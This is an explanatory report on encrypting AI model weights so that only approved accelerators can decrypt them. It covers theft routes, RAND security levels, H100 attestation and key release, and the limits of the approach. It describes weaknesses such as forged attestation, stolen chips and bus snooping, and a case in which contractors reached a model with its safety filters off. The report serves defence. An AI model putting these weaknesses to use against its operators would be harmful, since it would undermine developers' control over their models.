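# Hardware-locked encryption of AI model weights: which theft routes it closes and which it leaves open

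## What makes a stolen copy of a model usable

Hardware-locked encryption protects an AI model against theft. The developer encrypts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and releases the decryption key only to approved accelerators, the chips (GPUs, TPUs and similar) that perform the model's calculations. Someone who copies the encrypted file without the key gets unusable data that looks random.

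According to NVIDIA, the model stays encrypted until the hardware proves its state in a signed report (an attestation), and the host machine never has it in readable form. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) sets out a similar goal, weights that only authorised parties' GPUs can decrypt, but says the technology's success is "far from given".

The claim that stolen encrypted weights are useless is about right for a hacker who copies a file off a storage server. Whether it also holds for a bribed engineer, or for the company that owns the server, depends on the keys, chips and people involved, not just on whether the weights are encrypted.

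### Why the file is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, defines weights as all the parameters that a model learns from its training data. They are stored as numbers in one or more files. When a user sends a prompt, software turns the text into numbers, multiplies them through successive layers of weights, and turns the result back into text. The order and layout of those operations make up the model's architecture. None of this requires contact with the developer, so an accurate copy of the weights behaves like the original on any machines with the memory and software to run it.

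Stealing a model is attractive because training one costs far more than running it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than $5 per million tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These are 2024 figures. A thief who can run a stolen copy avoids the training cost and also benefits from the training data and algorithmic work that went into the model.

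Besides the weights, RAND says a thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is a weak barrier because it is simple enough for an engineer to remember, many employees have to know it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot take the stolen copy back, and loses every control over it that is outside the model, such as account bans, usage logs and filters on dangerous queries. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press coverage of a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

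A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 terabyte (TB) of weights. This size is realistic, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a range from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters for the largest models. If the operator spreads the model evenly over 16 accelerators, each holds 1,000 ÷ 16 = 62.5 gigabytes (GB) in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips inside the accelerator's package. An NVIDIA H100, with 80 GB, has room for that share and some of the working data that users' queries generate.

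A thief who copies the weights from only one of the sixteen chips gets a sixteenth of them, which is not a working model. Stealing the whole file from a server means moving 8 trillion bits, which takes about two and a quarter hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. RAND considers the large size of frontier models an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice and block.

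### At rest, in transit and in use

Encryption turns plaintext (readable data) into ciphertext (the same data, unreadable without a key). The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, describes data in storage as "at rest", data crossing a network as "in transit", and data being processed as "in use".

For weights at rest, the operator encrypts the file on disk and keeps the key elsewhere, so a stolen disk or backup is useless without the key. For weights in transit, the sending machine encrypts them and the receiving machine decrypts them, so an eavesdropper on the cable records only ciphertext. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) describes both protections as commonly deployed and calls protection of data in use "the new frontier".

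Encryption also changes what the operator has to guard. The ciphertext of the trillion-parameter model is still about 1 TB, but a key for AES-256, a standard cipher, is only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to smuggle out than the plaintext file was. The operator can be less strict about where the ciphertext is stored, but has to be far stricter about the key and every machine that uses it.

Data in use is harder to protect with encryption because arithmetic normally needs the unencrypted numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that inference, or running a trained model, requires full access to the weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation directly on encrypted data, would remove that requirement, but they judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Confidential computing* makes the general point that unauthorised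 people may still read or alter data while a cloud service processes it in clear text.

Engineers have therefore tried to confine the plaintext to protected hardware. The Consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by performing the computation in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that hardware isolates from the machine's own operator. The name "encryption in use" is slightly misleading, because the weights enter the TEE as ciphertext but must be decrypted inside it, and they stay available to the chip as plaintext for as long as the model serves users. In the example, that means 62.5 GB on each of sixteen chips, possibly for months.

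### Usable theft, use in place and imitation

A theft is usable when the thief ends up with all of the following:

- the weights in plaintext, or the ciphertext plus the key that opens it (a chip that will apply the key on the thief's behalf counts as having the key);
- the code needed to run the model, including its architecture;
- enough accelerators to hold and run it.

By this test, a stolen backup of the encrypted terabyte is unusable until the thief also has the 32-byte key. The thief can obtain the backup and the key in either order. The need for accelerators rules out many hobbyists but is unlikely to stop an organisation, since a modest company can obtain sixteen H100-class chips, and a patient thief can run a model more slowly on less suitable hardware.

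Misusing a model on its developer's servers is a different offence from stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from spring 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending queries to a model, and used Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which they could reach for roughly two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. That was enough because nobody had taken any weights. Anthropic could not have shut off a copy running on someone else's machines.

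In distillation, an imitator collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains a second model on them, so it ends up with new weights and has to pay for a training run to get them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse China-based AI companies of doing this to American frontier models. WDBO reported in September 2026 that Anthropic called one such case "industrial-scale" and covert, and said the aim was to build its model's abilities into a different one without permission. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, so its scale covers some attacks that fall outside the definition above.

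Encrypting the weights does not stop know-how from leaking. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation.

### Three attackers, five levels

An attacker's initial access matters at least as much as their skill. An outside thief starts with no legitimate access and has to break in. An insider is an employee or contractor who already has some access, perhaps to the weights or to the systems that manage the keys. A host owns or operates the machines that run the model.

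The host needs separate treatment because leading developers run their models largely on other companies' computers. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by November 2025 Anthropic had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft and was using accelerators designed by Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Each chip has its own security architecture, and at the time of writing Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing on the accelerator. The threats OpenAI lists are unauthorised cloud engineers, datacenter technicians, and adversaries who abuse their credentials or corrupt them. A customer who runs a developer's model on its own premises is also a host. A host can open the case, attach instruments and take its time, which an outside thief can't do without first getting into the building.

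Insider and outsider theft overlap in practice. An outside thief who takes over an engineer's laptop looks like that engineer to every system the engineer uses, and RAND notes that defences against insiders also work against outsiders who impersonate them.

Attackers also differ in skill and money, and RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) measure a developer's defences against attackers with progressively more of both. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet the requirements of SL1 to SL3.

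| Level | Attackers that the system should likely stop | Some protections for weights that enter at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Central, restricted storage; interfaces that hinder copying |
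| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage network; formal verification of key hardware |

RAND groups insiders and criminal gangs at SL3 because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. For SL5, it says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, which is a weaker claim than the table's heading suggests, and in 2024 it considered that level out of reach. It based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed closely about the bottom two levels and much less about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Confidential computing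 was one of the few points on which they overwhelmingly agreed, with the caveat that it was not ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) still uses the scale and turns its top level into detailed requirements.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. According to a Reuters account in the Jerusalem Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, the Financial Times relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, who formerly worked for the White House National Security Council and has studied how the two companies protect their models, said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). According to Faisal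 (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems.

That is a fair objection to the exact placement, but it weakens the broad picture less, because Anthropic's own statements support that picture. In May 2025 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's security measures as protection against non-state attackers. Faisal reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. Earlier in 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, also put frontier companies at roughly SL3. So "somewhere around level 3 and short of level 4" looks well supported, but there is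 less evidence for "just below".

Hardware-locked encryption is a form of confidential computing, which RAND first requires at SL4, a step neither company has completed. The encryption is only one part of that step, since RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4, up from two at SL3. Rosen's list of what the companies need consists mostly of other measures: isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control over suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow work on improving models.

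### Six premises and a time limit

For stolen encrypted weights to be useless to every attacker, six things have to be true together.

1. The cipher and the key wrapping hold. Key wrapping means encrypting one key under another so that it can travel safely. Nobody will guess a 256-bit key, which has about 10^77 possible values, but a mathematical advance could make guessing unnecessary. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, though a joint statement with other officials called the risk neither immediate nor widespread, as The Jerusalem Post reports.
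2. The people who control decryption are loyal, and no attacker has taken over their accounts or the software they rely on. An engineer who can lawfully load the weights has no cipher to break.
3. The chip does not leak plaintext. Each of the sixteen accelerators has to keep its 62.5 GB from someone who may be holding the board.
4. The key goes only to genuine approved hardware. If an attacker can forge the attestation, the key broker (the service that checks it) will send the key to an impostor.
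5. That hardware stays in approved hands. A stolen accelerator is perfectly genuine, and unless someone has struck it off the list of approved chips it may still pass the check.
6. Permitted use is not itself the harm. An attacker who wants answers from the model, and can get them through a legitimate account, has no need of the file.

How freely a thief can use a stolen model depends on how the protection failed. A broken cipher or a leaking chip can expose the unencrypted weights, which the thief can then copy without limit. Stealing the accelerators may yield only a model that runs on those machines. Harmful use through a legitimate account does not involve theft.

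Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three assurances that RAND wants from confidential computing at its upper security levels: a TEE protected against physical attack, a key that is generated inside the TEE and never leaves it, and audited, signed code that cannot leak the weights. These assurances don't cover where the hardware ends up or what authorised users do with the model. RAND's levels include other measures for these, such as guarded premises and query monitoring.

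A hardware lock is sufficient if the weights stop being worth protecting before a thief who has stolen the ciphertext can run the model. According to RAND, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the developer has published it. For unpublished models, RAND asks whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means. A model that no longer earns money because a better one has replaced it may still be dangerous, and therefore worth protecting, if attackers cannot yet get its capabilities elsewhere.

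A thief can store an encrypted model file and wait for a way to decrypt it. Faisal notes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, and an encrypted model file would suit that strategy throughout *v*. Changing the key after a theft protects only the operator's own copies, because the stolen file still opens with the old key. The operator therefore has to destroy every copy of the old key, and even that doesn't help if someone breaks the cipher.

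## How encrypted weights reach the accelerator and where they become readable

To run the trillion-parameter model, an operator has to move 1 TB of encrypted weights from storage into sixteen accelerators, and the weights have to be decrypted along the way. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how this works on NVIDIA's H100. The server's CPU decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU. The lock therefore depends on a CPU from Intel or AMD as much as on the accelerator.

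### Before the server starts

The developer generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the terabyte of weights with it. The developer then encrypts, or wraps, the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key management system (KMS), a service that uses keys on request without releasing them. This arrangement, called envelope encryption, lets the developer store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights. Replacing the wrapping key later requires re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key instead of the terabyte of weights.

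Until the encryption finishes, the weights are plaintext on the developer's training systems, and the lock does not protect any plaintext copies that stay there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either hardening those systems and destroying the plaintext as soon as the encrypted copy exists, or training the model inside a TEE so that even the developer's staff never have the plaintext. They leave the design of the second option open.

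Security also depends on where the KMS runs. A cloud provider's own KMS is the most convenient, since some of these services can already check attestation. But anyone the KMS's policy permits can read the weights without knowing the key, so an attacker who takes over the developer's cloud administrator account can edit the policy and have the KMS decrypt the model. Running the KMS on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer then has to secure the machine, connect it to an outside network and write attestation checks, which are easy to get wrong. The KMS can also run inside the same TEE as the model, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic say RAND's top two levels effectively require. Some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so a KMS inside one loses its keys if it is switched off.

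### How the broker releases the key

The operator starts a confidential virtual machine (CVM), a virtual machine running inside the CPU's trusted execution environment, and assigns GPUs to it. A loader program in the CVM copies in the ciphertext. The loader contains no secrets, so the host can read its code without learning anything about the model. The key exchange then goes roughly as follows:

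1. The loader asks the key broker for a challenge, a random number that the broker will accept only once. A recording of an old exchange is useless because it contains the wrong number.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The CPU signs a report containing the challenge, the public key and measurements (hashes that identify the software in the CVM). The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
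3. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the manufacturers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the measurements are on the approved list and that the challenge is fresh.
4. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key and the broker encrypts it with the temporary public key. The host carries the message but can't open it, because the private key never leaves the CVM.
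5. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights.

The temporary key pair also stops a relay attack. An attacker could forward a valid report from someone else's server and ask for the data key, but the reply can be decrypted only with the private key on that server, so the attacker can't read it. None of this helps if the attacker can forge the hardware's signature.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, published in July 2026, describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. A server that runs the model for months therefore needs the broker only while loading it. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the developer keep the KMS offline and connect it only when a server has to load the weights. An attacker could then ask the KMS to decrypt something only during that short window.

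### From the CPU to the GPU's registers

The weights are now plaintext inside the CVM, where any program can read them. The CPU encrypts the CVM's memory with a key unique to that CVM, so the host's operating system and anyone reading the server's memory chips get only ciphertext.

The weights travel to the GPU over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on cards, and the host can read or alter that traffic. The GPU also cannot directly access the CVM's private memory. The CVM therefore encrypts the weights again, with a session key that it shares with the GPU, and puts the result in a staging buffer that the GPU and the host can both read. One of the GPU's copy engines, which move data in and out, fetches the ciphertext, checks it for tampering and decrypts it into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that the host cannot reach.

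Each chip's 62.5 GB of weights then stays in HBM, in plaintext according to Gu and colleagues. The GPU copies pieces of it through its caches into registers, where it does the arithmetic.

The table lists the decryption points, the places where the weights or a key that opens them exist in readable form.

| Decryption point | What is readable there | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's training systems | All the weights | Until the developer destroys the plaintext |
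| KMS | The wrapping key, and briefly the data key | As long as the KMS keeps the wrapping key |
| CVM on the server's CPU | The data key and the weights it loads | During loading, or longer if the loader doesn't erase them |
| GPU memory, caches and registers | That GPU's share of the weights | As long as the model serves users |
| Links between GPUs, on some hardware | Whatever the GPUs send each other | While they exchange data |

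The CVM handles more of the weights than any single GPU does. H100 servers commonly have eight GPUs, so the example needs two servers. If each server has one CVM, that CVM handles 500 GB of weights and a key that decrypts the full terabyte. Gu and colleagues warn that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. They cite eight works on flaws in AMD's version of the technology and four on flaws in Intel's, and note that fixing such flaws requires timely firmware updates.

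### How an H100 proves what it is

NVIDIA publishes only outlines of this design and keeps most of the software closed. Gu and colleagues worked out the rest by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the GPU, reading the open parts of the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. Their server had eight H100s, but its configuration could protect only one at a time, so their experiments cover a single GPU.

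An H100 starts with a secure boot, in which each component checks the signature on the next one's code before it runs. On boards that include it, a separate Microchip controller checks the firmware of the GPU's Foundation Security Processor, and permanent code inside the GPU checks it again. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the first piece of code for the GPU System Processor, which manages start-up and resources, and that code checks and loads the rest. SEC2, a small processor that NVIDIA built for confidential computing, starts last. A host can write anything to the board's firmware storage, but the GPU should reject code without a valid signature.

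During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each chip's fuses. According to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read it. The GPU derives an attestation key from this identity key and measurements of the firmware it has just loaded, and signs its reports with the attestation key. A GPU running different firmware therefore derives a different attestation key.

A chain of five certificates connects the report to NVIDIA. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key. The certificates above it are for the device, the facility that provisioned it and the GPU model, with NVIDIA's root certificate at the top. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, in case an attacker has tampered with the driver that supplies the upper certificates. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then compares the report's 64 measurement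 records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver, and fails the GPU if any record doesn't match.

A developer using this system trusts NVIDIA to make the chip, install its secret, sign its certificates, answer revocation queries and decide which measurements are correct.

To protect the traffic, the GPU System Processor and the driver in the CVM agree on a master secret and derive the session keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys: six for the GPU System Processor, six for SEC2 and 32 for the eight copy engines. Each copy engine uses different keys for incoming and outgoing data, and for the driver and ordinary programs. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the GPU rejects old ciphertext that an attacker resends.

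The host's remaining route is through the GPU's control registers, which normally let an administrator inspect and configure the device. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most of them. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the entire 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error and 0.02% returned a non-zero value.

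That last group contains 1,042 fields, and NVIDIA has not explained what most registers do. They may be harmless management settings, but the researchers want NVIDIA to say what they are for and why the host needs them. The test covered only reading, so it shows little about what a host could do by writing to the registers that remain open.

Gu and colleagues found leaks in the traffic between CPU and GPU. Commands are encrypted but their headers aren't, so a host can follow which command is active and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The timing of certain transfers also reveals their size. They reported no leak of weights, but weights travel through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. There the researchers saw programs fetch the expected keys but had to infer what happened next. Re-encrypting the weights is therefore the least directly observed step in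 the sequence, though it follows from NVIDIA's stated design.

### Native support or a bridge from the CPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the term "native support" for accelerators that have their own TEE features. Such an accelerator can isolate its memory, encrypt its traffic and attest to its state. Without those features, the operator has to attach the accelerator to a TEE on the CPU and rely on the CPU or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) to block all other access to it.

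Native support allows two arrangements. The H100 uses one TEE on the CPU and another on the GPU, as described above. In the other arrangement, the broker releases the data key directly to the accelerator, so the CPU only passes along ciphertext it can't read, and the host software doesn't need a TEE.

| Design | Who gets the data key | Can the CPU read the weights? | Link between CPU and accelerator |
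|---|---|---|---|
| Native, one TEE | Accelerator | No | Encrypted |
| Native, two TEEs (H100) | CPU's TEE | Yes, inside its TEE | Encrypted |
| Bridge from the CPU | CPU's TEE | Yes, inside its TEE | Plaintext |

The single-TEE design is the best of these for protecting weights because it does not decrypt them in the CVM, which avoids the known problems of CPU TEEs. Changing the broker's policy would not be enough to implement this design on the H100, because the driver that sets up the GPU's protection runs inside the CVM.

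A bridge still keeps out a host who attacks only through software, if the isolation works. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the bridge is "not airtight" because the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted, and they name side-channel attacks as one danger. The operator can build the bridge by letting only the TEE's processor cores access the accelerator, or by treating the entire virtual machine as the TEE. The second way is simpler, but it puts an operating system and its services inside the protected area, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

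On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for frontier developers to use dedicated servers that belong to cloud providers or other companies. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This suits developers that don't want to depend on a cloud company's virtual machines, but it presumably also makes them responsible for securing more software close to the plaintext.

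### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin encrypt

The H100 belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. For a large model, the later Blackwell and Rubin generations differ mainly in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through a staging buffer | Encrypted, through a staging buffer as of driver 590 | Encrypted |
| GPU to GPU (NVLink) | Plaintext | Encrypted, up to 8 GPUs | Encrypted, up to 72 GPUs |
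| HBM | Plaintext behind a firewall | Encryption not established | Encryption not established |

Hopper can run several GPUs as one protected group in a mode NVIDIA calls Protected PCIe. According to an NVIDIA presentation cited by Gu and colleagues, this mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. During normal use, GPUs that share a model mostly exchange intermediate results, and the weights stay where they are. But weights do cross NVLink if the operator loads them onto one GPU and then copies them to the others. A developer can avoid this by loading the weights onto every GPU from the CPU.

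NVIDIA says its Blackwell B200 and B300 servers encrypt NVLink across up to eight GPUs. Eight B300 chips can hold the example's one-terabyte model, at 125 GB per chip, so the whole model can stay within one encrypted group. With sixteen chips in two servers, the operator would have to protect the connection between the servers separately.

Blackwell should eventually also drop the staging buffer. A newer method encrypts the PCIe link in hardware and lets an attested GPU read the CVM's private memory directly. But it needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the operating system, and Gu and colleagues report that the first parts of that support reached Linux only with version 6.19 in February 2026. With this method, the CVM would not have to encrypt the weights a second time, but it would still decrypt them from storage.

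NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a full rack. NVIDIA describes the rack as one security domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them, and VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus in the rack. All sixteen chips in the example would fit inside that domain.

Accounts conflict over whether Blackwell encrypts HBM or leaves it in plaintext. NVIDIA's July 2026 article on Blackwell mentions NVLink encryption but not HBM. Its product page says that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", which doesn't establish whether HBM is encrypted, and that Rubin "protects" GPU memory and register states. Protection need not mean encryption, since the H100 protects its memory with a firewall. HBM encryption would be a notable selling point, so its absence from these descriptions is some evidence, though not proof, that NVIDIA doesn't do it.

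A developer should assume for now that HBM holds plaintext on all three generations. If NVIDIA did encrypt it, the weights would be harder to steal by tapping the memory inside the package. The chip would still have to decrypt them on their way to the registers, so software with access to the GPU could still read them.

Other manufacturers' accelerators are harder to classify. Google's TPUs still lacked on-chip support in late 2025, so they would need some form of bridge. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe Amazon's protection as server-side. They say its Nitro system isolates workloads and keeps Amazon's own operators out, and an outside firm has reviewed the claim about operators. AMD's established technology, SEV-SNP, protects virtual machines on its CPUs, and an extension called SEV-TIO lets those virtual machines admit an attested device. Neither provides a TEE inside an AMD accelerator.

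When a developer uses several kinds of chip, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data center that hold them, as elsiejang1 points out. Serving a model from Rubin racks does not protect a copy that runs on an older or unprotected accelerator elsewhere.

### How many chips the key fits

"Approved accelerators" can mean anything from one chip to millions, depending on which parts of the attestation the broker checks.

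The broker can accept **any chip of an approved type**. It checks that the certificates trace back to NVIDIA and that the firmware is correct, but not which chip signed the report, so every genuine H100 qualifies. Someone who has stolen the ciphertext could buy an H100 server, install the approved software and send the broker a truthful report. The broker would release the key into a CVM that the thief can't read directly, but the thief would own the machine that holds the plaintext and could attack it in private for as long as it took. The broker can block this by accepting requests only from certain networks or accounts, but the protection then depends on the security of those networks or accounts.

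**A listed set of chips.** Each H100 has its own device certificate, so the broker can also check the chip's identity against a list, which has sixteen entries in the example. An H100 that the thief buys fails this check, so the thief needs one of the listed chips or its secret. The operator has to update the list whenever it replaces a broken GPU, and anyone who can edit the list can add a chip. The list should also include the CPUs, because the H100 design sends the data key to the CPU's TEE.

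In a per-chip scheme, the developer encrypts each chip's share of the weights under a separate key, which the broker releases only to that chip. If the model is split across 16 chips, a thief who extracts one key gets a sixteenth of it. This works best with the single-TEE design. On an H100 server with one CVM for all eight GPUs, the CVM would receive all eight keys, so an attacker inside it would get half the model. Replacing a GPU also means preparing its share of the weights again.

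For a frontier model that runs on a known set of machines, locking the weights to a list of those specific machines looks like the sensible minimum. Maintaining the list is little work relative to the value of the weights, and a thief would have to target machines on the list. Locking the weights to a type of hardware is easier to manage in a large cloud that constantly moves work between servers, which is probably its main attraction.

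### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published an open specification for such locks, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, which makes the customer the host. Existing confidential AI mostly protects the customer's data, but the new system "protects the model from the customer", said Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

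The manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique writes that it identifies the weights, lists the measurements of the serving software that may decrypt them and specifies the evidence the hardware must supply. The developer and the custodian, the party that runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker keeps its own record of which manifest to trust, because otherwise an attacker could write a more permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and present it with a request for the key.

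The key release follows the sequence above: a single-use challenge, CPU evidence, GPU evidence if the manifest requires it, and a data key sealed to the requesting CVM. The conditions Siddique describes concern approved software and the type of platform, so they lock the weights to a type of platform rather than to particular chips. A custodian who wants a narrower lock would need to add a check on individual chips.

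In a small demonstration by Siddique, the broker released a placeholder key for a request with the approved software measurement. It then refused the same request with a different measurement, which simulated a modification to the serving software, because that measurement was not on the accepted list.

This was a test of the broker's logic on made-up evidence, with no enclave running and no weights to decrypt. The same applies to the public test suite, whose 91 cases cover manifest signatures, key-release decisions, custody while the model runs and the treatment of derived models. All 91 pass, but Pogorelec notes that they use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. A broker could therefore pass every test and still mishandle a real H100's certificate chain, which ties the weights to an accelerator.

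OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on a real H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers at Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence that the protocol works with actual hardware, though it comes from the company selling the technology. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds so that a developer who audits the source code can confirm that the program in the CVM came from that code.

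The manifest adds expiring permission to the basic sequence. The serving software has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if it fails to, it must stop serving and erase its key. This lets a developer cut off a customer who breaks the contract, at least if the software follows these rules. Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that a change of status in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory. Because renewal requires the broker to be available all the time, a developer can't combine it with a KMS that is usually offline.

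An approved measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the program has a function for exporting the weights, the hardware will still attest to the program. The developer has to find such functions by reviewing the code before putting the program's measurement in the manifest.

### Why not compute on encrypted weights?

Homomorphic encryption would remove the two decryption points on the server. The host would multiply and add ciphertexts, and the encrypted result would decrypt to the right answer. The accelerators would never hold readable weights, so it would hardly matter who owned them.

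A toy version shows both how this is possible and why it is expensive. Choose a secret odd number, 101. To encrypt the bit 1, add a small even number as noise and a multiple of 101:

- 1 + 6 + (7 × 101) = 714
- 1 + 4 + (5 × 101) = 510

Someone who knows the secret number, 101, decrypts a ciphertext by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The ciphertexts 714 and 510 leave remainders of 7 and 5, so both decrypt to 1. Someone without the secret can still multiply them to get 364,140. Dividing that by 101 leaves a remainder of 35, which is odd, so the product decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1.

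Multiplying by 510 again should give a remainder of 35 × 5 = 175, but remainders can't exceed 100, so it wraps around to 74. Because 74 is even, the result decrypts to 0 instead of 1. The noise grows with every multiplication until the result decrypts incorrectly. Real schemes use enormous numbers to leave room for noise, and they need an extra procedure, called bootstrapping, to reduce it during long calculations. Each multiplication in the model becomes many operations on much larger numbers. Language models also use operations other than addition and multiplication, which many schemes have to approximate.

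Pattern Labs and Anthropic rejected the method for AI inference in June 2025 without giving a figure for the slowdown. The method would have to replace confidential computing hardware, which has only a small effect on speed. NVIDIA ran a 397-billion-parameter model on a B300 server with confidential computing on and off, and the protection reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on the workload. An operator therefore has little reason to accept a large slowdown unless it thinks the hardware lock will fail.

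In the basic form of homomorphic encryption, the key that decrypts the model's output also decrypts its weights, so the developer can't give the key to the host or the customer and would have to decrypt every response itself. A language model generates text one token at a time, using each token to calculate the next, so every token would need a round trip to the developer unless the host could also choose tokens under encryption.

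## Theft routes that encryption closes

The accelerator has to work on plaintext, so the hardware lock can only prevent theft of usable weights from places where they are still encrypted. In the H100 design, the storage servers, the network, the host's own memory and the PCIe link handle only ciphertext. A thief who copies the trillion-parameter model from any of these places gets a terabyte of encrypted data and can't run the model.

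### What the thief gets from each route

A thief who copies the storage server or a backup gets the encrypted weights, and often the wrapped data key, but cannot unwrap the key and decrypt the weights without the KMS. Encryption is especially useful for backups because organisations tend to guard them less carefully than the live system.

A transfer between data centers normally has two layers of encryption. The developer encrypts the file before sending it, and the connection then encrypts everything that passes through it. A thief who taps the cable and breaks the connection's encryption still gets only the encrypted file.

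Operators with thousands of servers have to replace disks that fail, and some of those disks leave the building without being properly wiped. Flash drives can also keep remnants of deleted files where ordinary software can't reach them. If a disk only ever held ciphertext, careless disposal doesn't expose the weights.

A cloud administrator can normally copy a virtual machine's memory while it runs, but if the machine is a CVM, the copy is ciphertext. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that nobody with privileged access to the host, network or data center should be able to see weights or keys "through normal platform control". Its claim doesn't cover physical attacks, side channels or flaws in the software inside the CVM. The administrator can still switch the machine off, but that doesn't expose the weights.

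Snooping on the links inside a server used to reveal more. Gu and colleagues cite studies by Hu and colleagues in 2020 and Zhu and colleagues in 2021 showing that an attacker could reconstruct deep learning models by listening to memory and PCIe traffic. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Encrypted Deep Learning Accelerators*, a 2021 paper by Zuo, Hua and colleagues, describes a simple version of the threat, in which the attacker attaches a device to the wires between an accelerator and its separate memory chips and records the entire model as the accelerator reads it.

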